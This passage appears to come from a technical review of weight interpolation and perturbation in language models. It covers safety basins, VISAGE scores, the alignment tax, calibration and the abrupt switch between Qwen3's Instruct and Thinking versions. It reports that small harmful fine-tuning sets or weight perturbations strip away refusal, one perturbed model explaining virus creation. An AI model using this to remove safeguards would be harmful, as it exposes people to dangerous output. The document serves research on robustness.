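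The prompt format has to stay the same along the whole interpolation line. Suppose, using invented rates, that the base model complies with 100% of requests in plain text and 70% with the chat template, while the chat model complies with 5% and 0%. Testing each model in its usual format would show a fall of 100 points. The fall within one format is 95 points in plain text or 70 with the template, and only these two figures compare the weights alone. Neither format is neutral, so both are worth testing. Keeping the turn markers but dropping the system prompt would also leave the base model with no refusal-like words to copy.

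### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues then looked for the same flatness in other directions. They took four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) and added random noise to the weights of each layer:

θ_i + α ‖θ_i‖ d_i / ‖d_i‖

Here θ_i is the vector of weights in layer i, d_i is a random direction, and the bars denote vector length. At α = 0.1, the added noise is a tenth as long as θ_i.

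All four models kept refusing while α was small. Once the perturbation passed a certain size, which differed between models, the harmful-compliance rate rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusal stays intact a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines it formally as the set of perturbations, up to some maximum size, at which harmful compliance stays below a chosen threshold. The basin also appeared when Peng and colleagues used a different set of requests, and when they replaced the keyword detector with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Llama 2 13B Chat had a wider basin than the 7B version.

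Capability changed more gradually. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on three MMLU subjects along one random direction and concluded that capability peaks at the original weights and declines slowly from there. However, the algebra score had another peak at α = 0.2, and the US foreign policy score was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at the original weights (α = 0).

They also printed some of the perturbed model's replies. At α = −0.25, the model explained how to create viruses and still correctly added up a start-up's spending. At α = 0.25, it refused the virus request but failed to add up the spending correctly. At α = ±0.5, it answered both with gibberish, which a keyword detector counts as compliance. The text stayed fluent up to about α = ±0.4, so gibberish doesn't explain the whole step, but the high compliance rates at the outer edges don't show that the model was willing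 to do harm. The model at α = −0.25 is roughly what a study of alignment at fixed capability needs, though one correct sum is very little evidence that its capability is intact.

### A score for the basin, and what it predicts

Peng and colleagues turn the basin into a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, where S(α) < S_max

S(α) is the harmful-compliance rate at α, and S_max is 100. The score is the average number of points by which the perturbed models' compliance rates fall below 100. Peng and colleagues average it over three random directions. The condition at the end excludes models that comply with every request. Taken literally, it gives a score of 100 to any model that refuses everything inside its basin and nothing outside, however narrow the basin is. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring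 width separately.

The score also depends heavily on the prompt. An earlier Mistral model scored 74.11 with its default system prompt and 20.78 with none.

The researchers intended the score to predict, before any fine-tuning, how much damage fine-tuning would do. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, a model built from the Llama 2 base model, on small sets of harmful examples. The table gives harmful-compliance rates on all 520 AdvBench requests.

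| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Llama 2 has a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna and complied less after every run, and Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that VISAGE measures the risk. But a score unrelated to the risk would still rank two models correctly half the time. Susceptibility also concerns how much misalignment rises, and Vicuna started higher. Misalignment rose by 85.0, 90.0 and 95.2 points for Llama 2 and by 86.7, 91.5 and 94.2 points for Vicuna. The difference is under two points in every run, and at 100 examples Llama 2 rose more.

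Later results don't clearly support the prediction either. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples. Within each model, the selections of examples that led to lower VISAGE scores also led to higher harmful-compliance rates. But contrary to the prediction, Qwen2.5-7B started with a higher score than Llama-3.1-8B (78.5 versus 67.7), and training on randomly chosen examples raised its harmful compliance more (10.6 points versus 6.6). Bach and colleagues set the range of perturbations separately for each model, so the two scores may not be comparable.

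The basin's size in random directions is a poor guide to when a model will leave it, partly because training doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Peng and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning moves Llama 2 Chat out of its basin, while mixing in 100 safe examples keeps it inside. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin at about 251, measured as the length of the change in weights. The base and chat versions of that model are only 26 apart, so if distance alone mattered, the base model would refuse as reliably as the chat model.

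Chen and colleagues also moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights in the directions that training on insecure and secure code would move them. Refusal broke down much sooner in the insecure direction, while MMLU scores held up about equally well in both. They offer this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, but they tested refusal, not dispositions. Experiments with safety vectors have measured the angle between harmful fine-tuning and the alignment vector, which also matters.

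### Whether the step belongs to the model

The step could be a threshold effect of greedy decoding, like the jump in the refusal example for Zephyr. Chen and colleagues found that yes/no scoring produces basins for capability too. Scored by whether its generated code worked, Qwen2.5-7B got 0.88 at the original weights, 0.80 at a perturbation of 0.003 (on their own scale), 0.11 at 0.0055 and 0 at 0.006. A benchmark based on the probabilities of answers gave a smooth curve. Chen and colleagues attribute Peng and colleagues' gradual capability curves to scoring based on probabilities. If they are right, the contrast between safety and capability is weak evidence that safety has a special shape.

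Chen and colleagues still think the basin is more than a threshold effect. They made nine randomly perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-7B and asked each for a plan to hack a government database. Every copy refused, though the wording of the greedy replies varied. However, the replies they print all open with the same apology and the words "I can't assist with". Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In their ICLR 2025 paper, the Llama 2 7B base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when it was made to begin its replies with "I apologize". The later words in the Qwen replies could therefore vary while the opening stayed on the same side of the threshold.

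On the other hand, an average over 80 requests changes steeply only if most of them switch at about the same perturbation. The model may refuse them all through one shared mechanism, or the requests may just be very similar, as AdvBench's tend to be. Chen and colleagues found no clear basin in Qwen2.5-0.5B and wider basins in larger models using the same scoring, so the basin must depend partly on the model.

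A model may refuse a harmful request in one sampling run but not in another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four chat models 876 harmful requests, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts in different runs. Verdicts on requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable. Overall refusal rates don't show this variation, and *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports that six models refused about as often under greedy decoding as under sampling. Greedy decoding is therefore good enough for comparing two finished models' overall refusal rates, but it can't show where responses to a particular request begin to vary between runs.

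The log-odds of refusal would reveal changes inside the flat region. A model that refuses a request with probability 0.999 and one that refuses it with probability 0.6 both refuse under greedy decoding, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 0.4, and a much smaller change might make the second comply. If the log-odds fall steadily across the flat region, the models in it do differ in alignment. If the log-odds stay level and then collapse, the step in the refusal rate reflects an abrupt change in the models and is not an artifact of greedy decoding.

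This measurement takes little compute. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of first tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will begin with "I can't", an opening that accounts for about 88% of its refusals. This probability predicts refusal only moderately well. When a request that the model refuses is paired with one that it answers, the refused request has the higher probability about 76% of the time. A base model may also refuse in different words, so a study of the whole line between base and chat weights would need a list of openings that suits both models.

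### Capability on the interpolation path

Peng and colleagues measured only refusal in the models interpolated between Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Their capability scores, fluency tests and sample replies all come from random perturbations of the chat model, so the interpolated models in the flat region might match the chat model on MMLU or fall several points short. Peng and colleagues also didn't test how often the interpolated models refuse harmless requests, what dispositions they have, or how they respond to harmful fine-tuning.

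The need to preserve capability can limit how far an experimenter can interpolate. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) mixes each original model with a version trained to stay safe when something disturbs its internal activations. The trained version's share is as large as possible, up to 0.5, while keeping accuracy within 5 points of the original model's on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. For the three models studied, that share was only 0.2 or 0.3.

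## Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5: test scores between base and instruct weights

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) mixed the released base and instruct versions of Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion weights), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 7 billion) and Llama 3.1 8B in steps of 0.1, and scored the mixtures on standard benchmarks. Peng and colleagues had not measured capability between the base and chat weights of Llama 2. Hu and colleagues wanted to repair damage that post-training does to a model, but their scores also show that capability mostly does not stay fixed between the base and instruct weights.

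### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of abilities a model suffers during alignment training. Lin, Lin and colleagues measured it in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). They taught the model to follow instructions, then trained it on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their main method, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

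Lin and colleagues then averaged the weights from before and after the preference training. This kept more ability at a given reward than nearly every other method they tried, including early stopping, penalties on changing the weights and a stronger KL penalty. Mixing pretraining text into the preference training did better only on reading comprehension, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data.

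To explain this, they analysed two simple classifiers. Each relies on n weak clues, of which n_o are common to both, and each clue fails with probability p. If the two tasks have the same classes, averaging the classifiers raises accuracy from F((1 − p)√n) to

F(√2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n_o))

where F is an increasing function. With no clues in common, the quantity inside F grows by a factor of √2, just as it would if one classifier had twice as many clues. With all clues in common, nothing changes. Averaging also gains nothing if the tasks have no classes in common. Lin and colleagues reasoned that the early layers of a language model do work that every task needs, such as representing words, so averaging should help most there. When they averaged only the first 8 of 26 layers, both the reward and the task scores did improve.

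They then gave each third of the network its own mixing ratio, chosen to maximise reward for a given average ratio. On Zephyr-7B, this raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. Splitting the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because of overfitting. An experimenter who wants fixed capability could instead choose the ratios to keep task scores level while the reward changes.

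### Scores at the two ends

The line that Lin and colleagues studied starts, like Zephyr's, from a model that already follows instructions. Hu and colleagues start from the base model. They used five tests:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with ten answer options instead of four
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- BBH, 23 tasks that mostly need several steps of reasoning
- MATH, here only the hardest level of a set of competition problems
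- IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as a minimum length

Each cell below gives the base score and then the instruct score, in percent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9, 29.8 | 29.5, 29.0 | 40.6, 50.0 | 7.3, 38.1 | 20.9, 70.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4, 39.8 | 34.7, 33.6 | 54.3, 63.3 | 16.3, 55.8 | 19.4, 77.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4, 47.8 | 35.0, 36.2 | 61.7, 67.2 | 24.9, 63.1 | 20.3, 80.6 |
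| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7, 28.1 | 28.3, 26.2 | 40.5, 42.4 | 8.9, 21.8 | 22.7, 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1, 32.8 | 28.4, 28.8 | 46.4, 46.6 | 15.9, 37.5 | 20.9, 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6, 43.1 | 32.3, 30.3 | 53.7, 53.7 | 22.6, 49.0 | 29.4, 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7, 37.7 | 31.5, 29.1 | 46.5, 50.7 | 5.9, 19.9 | 7.8, 73.0 |

The base and instruct versions of a model usually score within three points of each other on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but the instruct version is far ahead on MATH in every pair. Gemma's gap on MATH is expected because Google's post-training rewarded correct mathematics and working code as well as harmlessness, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Interpolating between the base and instruct weights therefore adds or removes mathematical training along with alignment. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar post-training, plus a mode in which the model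 reasons before answering, so interpolating between Gemma 4's versions would also add or remove reasoning training.

Some of these gaps depend on the test set-up. Google reports 60.6% on MMLU-Pro for the 12B instruct model, more than 20 points above the score here. Hu and colleagues showed the model five solved examples and needed its probabilities for the answer options, so it apparently could not reason in writing before answering. This may disadvantage an instruct model, since its training rewards worked solutions.

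Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that evaluation choices can decide which version looks better. They gave 16 models 20 attempts at each problem. Without solved examples in the prompt, the instruct version of Llama 3 70B scored 32.7 points below its base on a school mathematics test. With eight examples, the gap was about 4 points. They used a different sampling method for base models, which may have raised those models' scores. On another mathematics test, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points above the instruct version under one automatic grader and 0.8 points above it under another.

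### The peak between the ends

For Gemma 3 12B, the whole path looks like this:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 35.7 | 57.8 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 35.3 | 61.1 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 62.7 | 46.8 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 33.6 | 62.9 | 52.9 | 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 33.1 | 62.5 | 55.1 | 76.2 |
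| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 33.6 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 |
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 | 55.1 | 75.4 |
| 1.5 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 57.2 | 33.9 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 24.7 | 31.7 | 0.6 | 10.4 |

The MMLU-Pro score peaks at λ = 0.4, 4.4 points above the instruct model's score. For the 27B model, it peaks at 51.9% at λ = 0.5, 4.1 points above the instruct model's score. The base model outscores the instruct model in both cases, so the gains over the base model are only 1.9 and 2.5 points. Even these gains are unlikely to be chance, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so its small peak could be chance.

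The other three columns show no peak in the middle. BBH levels off, and MATH and IFEval climb almost all the way to the instruct model. Hu and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 as a default, but at that setting the 12B model scores 43.0% on MATH and 47.5% on IFEval, well below the instruct model's 55.8% and 77.1%.

The best λ for MMLU-Pro also differs between families. It is 0.7 to 0.9 for Qwen2.5, while Llama 3.1 8B has no peak. *EpiCaR* (2026), which interpolates between base models and versions fine-tuned for reasoning, often finds the best balance of accuracy and reliable confidence at 0.6 to 0.8. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports no peak for a different kind of model, which picks a decision in a single pass instead of writing text. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and the halfway model scored 6.9 points above the average of those two scores.

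Hu and colleagues argue that mixing helps more as models grow. In Gemma 3, the best gain over the instruct model on MMLU-Pro is 0.8 points at 4B and more than 4 at 12B and 27B. Part of that increase comes from measuring against the instruct model, which beats its base at 4B but loses to it at the larger sizes. In Qwen2.5, the gains are 1.3, 5.0 and 2.8 points in order of model size, with no clear trend.

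The larger Gemma models also have smoother curves, so a small error in λ matters less for them. However, Hu and colleagues plotted each curve on a scale from 0 to 1, which magnifies noise in a model whose score hardly changes. For example, the 1B model scores 11.2% as base and 14.2% as instruct, and guessing would give 10%.

It is unclear why a mixture would score higher than both the base and instruct models. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes the weights into a narrow valley of low loss, that the base model lies in a broader one, and that moving back towards the base model improves generalisation. They offer no formal theory and did not measure the shape of the loss. The clue-sharing argument of Lin and colleagues may also explain the result. It is also possible that a half-instruct model just suits this test format better. Letting every mixture reason before it answers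 would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why equal ends do not mean a flat path

The base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 3B differ by 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 0.4 on GPQA and 0.2 on BBH, so they would pass a simple check for fixed capability. But the mixture at λ = 0.9 scores 37.8% on MMLU-Pro, about 5 points above the instruct model and nearly 6 above the base.

Two effects of post-training can cancel at the ends without cancelling in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training adds 6 points by teaching the model the exam format and removes 6 by making it forget facts. If the gain arrives early, as 6(2λ − λ²), and the loss arrives late, as 6λ², the net change is

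6(2λ − λ²) − 6λ² = 12λ(1 − λ)

This is zero at both ends and 3 points at λ = 0.5. Measuring only the ends can't distinguish this model from one in which nothing changed.

Matching two versions on a single benchmark doesn't hold capability fixed either. Gemma 3 12B scores almost the same on MMLU-Pro at λ = 0 and λ = 0.8 (42.4% and 42.1%), but its MATH score rises from 16.3% to 52.9%. If the λ = 0.8 version proved more susceptible to harmful fine-tuning, its better mathematics would be as good an explanation as its extra alignment.

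### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b of the N answers fall in group b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. If a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 30 right, and answers 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right, its error is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.27.

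Post-training raised calibration error in every model tested. On MMLU-Pro, the error was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the instruct versions. Llama 3.1 8B's error rose less, from 0.06 to 0.19. The increases came from higher confidence. On GPQA, the average confidence of the larger Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed by about one percentage point.

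Mixing the base and instruct weights recovers part of the loss. At λ = 0.4, where Gemma 3 12B scores highest on MMLU-Pro, its error is 0.22, compared with 0.02 for the base model and 0.53 for the instruct model. At λ = 0.5, the 27B model also has an error of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for its base model and 0.48 for its instruct model. Mixing does not always help. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, some mixtures had an error of 31%, while the fully trained model had an error of only 4%.

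Overconfident models also give less varied answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten replies to each of 200 questions and sorted each set of ten into groups. The Qwen3-14B base model averaged 9.3 groups per question, and its instruct version averaged 3.6. Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 7.9, so the effect varies widely between developers. Hu and colleagues found Gemma mixtures whose answers were both useful and more varied. Their best mixture scored 20.4 on a test of predicting how groups of people answer surveys and experiments, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruct model.

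Confidence could influence susceptibility even where accuracy is equal. Fine-tuning on a bad answer starts from a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. A model with p = 0.01 starts at 4.6 and one with p = 0.1 at 2.3, so the same training data affect them differently. Hu and colleagues did not fine-tune their mixtures, so the size of this effect is unknown. An experimenter could reduce the difference by dividing each model's logits by a suitable constant (temperature scaling), which changes confidence but not the top answer.

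### Other ways of averaging, and going past the end

The main results use spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) θ_base + sin(λΩ) θ_instruct] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors. A straight average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either, and SLERP avoids this by following an arc. When the angle is small, the two methods give nearly the same result. At Ω = 10° and λ = 0.5, SLERP multiplies each model's weights by 0.502 instead of 0.5.

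Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) also tried DARE-TIES, which sets a random share of the entries in the instruct-minus-base vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. They report in the preprint that they kept 90% of the entries. DARE-TIES can also resolve sign conflicts between several such vectors, but here there is only one. The choice of method made little difference to accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B peaked at 44.3% with SLERP, 44.2% with straight averaging and 44.0% with DARE-TIES.

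Every score falls beyond λ = 1. Hu and colleagues describe a cliff, although scores drop by less than two points on each test at the first step and fall faster after that. By λ = 2, the 12B model scores close to chance on MMLU-Pro and solves almost none of the MATH problems. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that extrapolating from base to instruct weights made a model worse. The second-order error derived for Zephyr is 18 times as large at λ = 2 as at λ = 1.1. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* lists model merging among the methods used to build the Gemma 3 models, so their weights may tolerate averaging unusually well, though evidently not extrapolation.

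### How alignment changes along the path

If IFEval counts as a measure of alignment, the Gemma path varies alignment widely, from 19% to 77% at 12B, while MMLU-Pro stays within 4.5 points. If it counts as a measure of capability, as Domingues and colleagues treat it, the path is far from holding capability fixed. Hu and colleagues list it as task performance but also plot it as a measure of alignment. Under either reading, IFEval doesn't measure harm, since a model can obey a word limit while explaining how to make a weapon.

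The preprint contained no safety test, but Hu and colleagues ran two for the published version, on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. One was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Its results resembled those of a capability test, with Gemma scoring 56.2% as base, 58.8% at λ = 0.5 and 56.4% as instruct. The mixtures scored slightly higher than both the base and instruct models, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that no mixture is less safe than the base model.

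The other test was ToxiGen, which concerns hateful statements about minority groups. Higher scores are safer.

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |

Between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the Gemma score jumps by 28 points, while none of the five capability scores moves by more than 1.6. By these scores, the two models are the closest in the study to a pair that differs in alignment but not in capability, but the test is a weak measure of alignment. Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of generated text, but the evaluation software they used normally runs it as a yes/no question about whether a given statement is hateful. Gemma's score stays at 43.2% or 43.3% from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, as it would if the model gave the same answer to almost every statement. The jump may therefore show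 the model starting to answer the question properly. It is weak evidence of what the model would write, and neither test measures refusal.

The last tenth of the path looks odd in other columns too. Llama 3.1 8B gains 31 points on IFEval between λ = 0 and λ = 0.9, then 34 more in the final step. Qwen2.5 1.5B gains 1.4 points on MATH over the first nine tenths and 11.5 in the last. Real jumps are possible, and one occurs between two post-trained Qwen3 models. But the tests may also have used different settings for the released models than for the mixtures, such as a different chat template.

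Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval scores do suggest a measurement problem. With straight averaging, it scored 43%, 27%, 50% and 33% at λ = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while SLERP mixtures with almost the same weights improved steadily. Gemma's calibration error points the other way. At λ = 1.1, which also required merging, the error is close to the released instruct model's and well above the error at λ = 0.9. Passing the instruct model through the merging software at λ = 1, and adding points at 0.95 and 0.99, would show whether the jump comes from the weights or from the set-up.

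## Qwen3: an abrupt change of behaviour between two post-trained models

Alibaba trained two chat versions of its Qwen3-4B model. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version writes a long passage of reasoning, ending with a closing marker, before it answers. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) interpolated between the two (λ = 0 is Instruct, λ = 1 is Thinking) and did the same with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

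Interpolating between these two models varies the style of reasoning, not alignment. It is useful here because Wu and colleagues sampled many replies to each prompt at closely spaced values of λ, so their results show how a trained behaviour switches on. Both models use the chat format, so the prompt-format problem in the Llama 2 experiment doesn't arise.

### Three stages

Wu and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, and 8 replies to each prompt in IFEval and in a 198-question subset of GPQA. The scores below for Qwen3-4B are averages over all replies, in percent. The marker column gives the share of IFEval replies that contained the closing marker, and the shares on the other two tests were similar.

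| λ | Replies with marker | IFEval | Tokens per IFEval reply | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 0 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 52.2 | 48.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 55.8 | 61.3 |
| 0.5 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| 0.6 | 99.6 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 71.0 | 66.2 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 80.5 | 66.2 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 100 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 80.4 | 65.8 |

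Up to λ = 0.4, the marker hardly ever appears, though AIME scores rise by 9 points. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it goes from appearing in almost no replies to appearing in almost all, while the IFEval score reaches its lowest point and recovers. Above 0.6, the main change is that replies get longer. AIME replies grow from 12,681 to 22,813 tokens, but accuracy stops improving at λ = 0.8.

### Reasoning starts before the marker appears

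The share of replies containing the marker makes the change look more sudden than it is. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B had gained 20 of the total 24.5 points by λ = 0.4, where only 4% of its replies contained the marker. Qwen3-30B-A3B already matched its Thinking version on GPQA at λ = 0.5 (69.8% against 69.1%), with the marker in 1.5% of its replies.

Wu and colleagues print a reply that suggests why. They asked the 4B model at λ = 0.4 to pick one of three set phrases and write nothing else. It reasoned for a paragraph in the style of the Thinking model, wrote a tool-call marker instead of the marker that ends the reasoning, and then gave its answer. So part of the change between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 is that the model becomes able to close its reasoning correctly.

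This probably also explains the dip in IFEval. IFEval checks replies mechanically, and evaluation software commonly discards the reasoning first. Without the marker, the software can't detect where the reasoning ends, so the whole passage counts as the answer and breaks the instruction. Wu and colleagues give the related explanation that some prompts limit the answer's length. Their sampling settings don't explain the dip, since trying 12 combinations at λ = 0.4 changed the score by only 1.6 points.

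### Layers and model size

To find which layers produce the behaviour, Wu and colleagues applied the λ = 0.8 mixture to some of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B and left the others at their Instruct values. These are the results on AIME 2025.

| Layers mixed | Replies with marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 0% | 46.6% |
| First third | 0% | 42.5% |
| Middle third | 10.6% | 54.7% |
| Last third | 31.2% | 51.4% |
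| First two thirds | 48.1% | 59.1% |
| Last two thirds | 100% | 69.5% |
| All | 99.95% | 80.5% |

Wu and colleagues write that no single third of the layers produces any thinking behaviour, but in their own figures the middle third alone produces the marker in 11% of replies and the last third alone in 31%. Together they produce it in 100%. The S-shaped curve from the Zephyr refusal example may explain this jump without a strong interaction between the two thirds. The Instruct model produced no marker in 1,920 replies. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, its log-odds are −7.6, and mixing the middle third adds 5.5 while mixing the last third adds 6.8. Adding both gives log-odds of 4.7, or a marker share of 99%, so contributions that simply add up in log-odds can produce an abrupt switch.

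Accuracy and the marker depend on different weights. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. When Wu and colleagues left the feed-forward parts at their Instruct values, the marker share fell to 0.7%. When they left the attention parts at their Instruct values, the marker share stayed at 99.9%, but AIME accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. They did not test refusal, but if it also depended mainly on one kind of weight, interpolating only those weights might disturb capability less.

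The larger model switches later. At λ = 0.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced the marker in at most 5% of replies on any test. At 0.6 it did so in 48% of AIME replies, 74% of IFEval replies and 90% of GPQA replies, and by 0.8 it did so in practically all replies. For a pair built on Llama 3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues place the change between 0.4 and 0.8. The same λ can correspond to different amounts of behavioural change in different models, so a study comparing the susceptibility of two models at λ = 0.5 could include one that has mostly switched and another that has barely started to.

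### Smooth curves from the same models

Other researchers have described similar paths as smooth or predictable. They mostly agree with Wu and colleagues about what the models do, but plot different measures.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* reports a smooth trade-off between accuracy and length for the same Qwen3-4B pair. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests does seem to rise smoothly, from 78.4% at λ = 0 to 81.0% at 0.3, 85.3% at 0.5 and 89.9% at 0.7. But the marker share rose more abruptly, from 0% at λ = 0.3 to between 50% and 83% at 0.5, depending on the test, and at least 98% at 0.7.

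The paper also finds that the main direction of variation in the model's activations had a correlation of 0.974 with λ. Behaviour can still change abruptly when activations move steadily, because they can cross a threshold. A theorem in the paper shows that accuracy never falls as λ rises, provided the slope of the accuracy curve always differs from its average by less than that average. The AIME scores of Wu and colleagues fail this condition, because their average slope is 33.8 points per unit of λ but the slope between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 is 85.

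*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied both Qwen3 pairs. The Instruct and Thinking weights of the 4B model differ by 7.9% of the norm of the Instruct weights, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs of models that earlier researchers had merged successfully. Even so, averaging the weights never made the models collapse. Accuracy and output length changed slowly at low λ, then rose quickly between about 0.6 and 0.7.

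Lan and colleagues examined that interval in steps of 0.01, repeating each measurement 20 times. The 30B model made most of its gain on AIME 2024 between 0.60 and 0.63, and on the harder AIME 2025 between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three competitions, it began to improve significantly only around 0.69. An average over all three would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one competition.

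They suggest that a merged model resembles a checkpoint from a training run that turns the Instruct model into the Thinking model, so a halfway merge would be roughly halfway through that training. They concede that the idea has no mathematical foundation and that Alibaba did not train the models that way. They also found that some merged models mixed the two styles of reply or left stray reasoning markers in the text, faults that would need explaining if merged models resembled checkpoints.

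Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, interpolated between a model trained on multiple-choice questions and one trained on open-ended questions, and plotted the share of replies that used each of two reasoning strategies. On a mathematics test, the share that reasoned from details to general principles fell steadily from nearly 85% to about 15%. But they assigned each reply to a single strategy, so a 50% share could mean that half the replies clearly used each strategy or that every reply blended the two.

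Averaging over unrelated tests can also make a path look predictable. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) merged eight fine-tuned versions of one model, fitted a quadratic formula to the scores of 36 mixtures, and used it to predict the average scores of 150 new mixtures across instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma's mathematics score alone, the correlation was −0.24. A formula that predicts the average well may therefore predict a single behaviour, such as refusal, poorly.

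### What a halfway model could be

Suppose a model halfway between base and chat weights complies with 50% of harmful requests, counting a partial answer as half. It could always refuse half of the requests and always answer the others (switching by prompt). It could refuse each request in half of its replies and answer it in the rest (switching by reply). Or it could always give a partial answer, such as general information with a warning. Only the last is an intermediate behaviour, which is what "half aligned" ordinarily means.

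The difference could affect how susceptible a model is to misalignment from fine-tuning. A model that switches from reply to reply already gives full harmful answers half the time, so fine-tuning only has to make them more common, whereas a model that always gives partial answers would have to learn to give full ones. Three models with the same harmful-compliance rate might show different amounts of misalignment after the same training, though this is only a prediction.

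In the Qwen3-4B data, some of the switching occurs between replies to the same prompt. At λ = 0.5, the average IFEval score was 68.8%, but at least one of the eight replies succeeded for 93.0% of prompts. This 24-point gap comes entirely from prompts with mixed results, because prompts that always succeed or always fail add equally to both figures. The gap is only 6 points for the Instruct model and 8 for the Thinking model.

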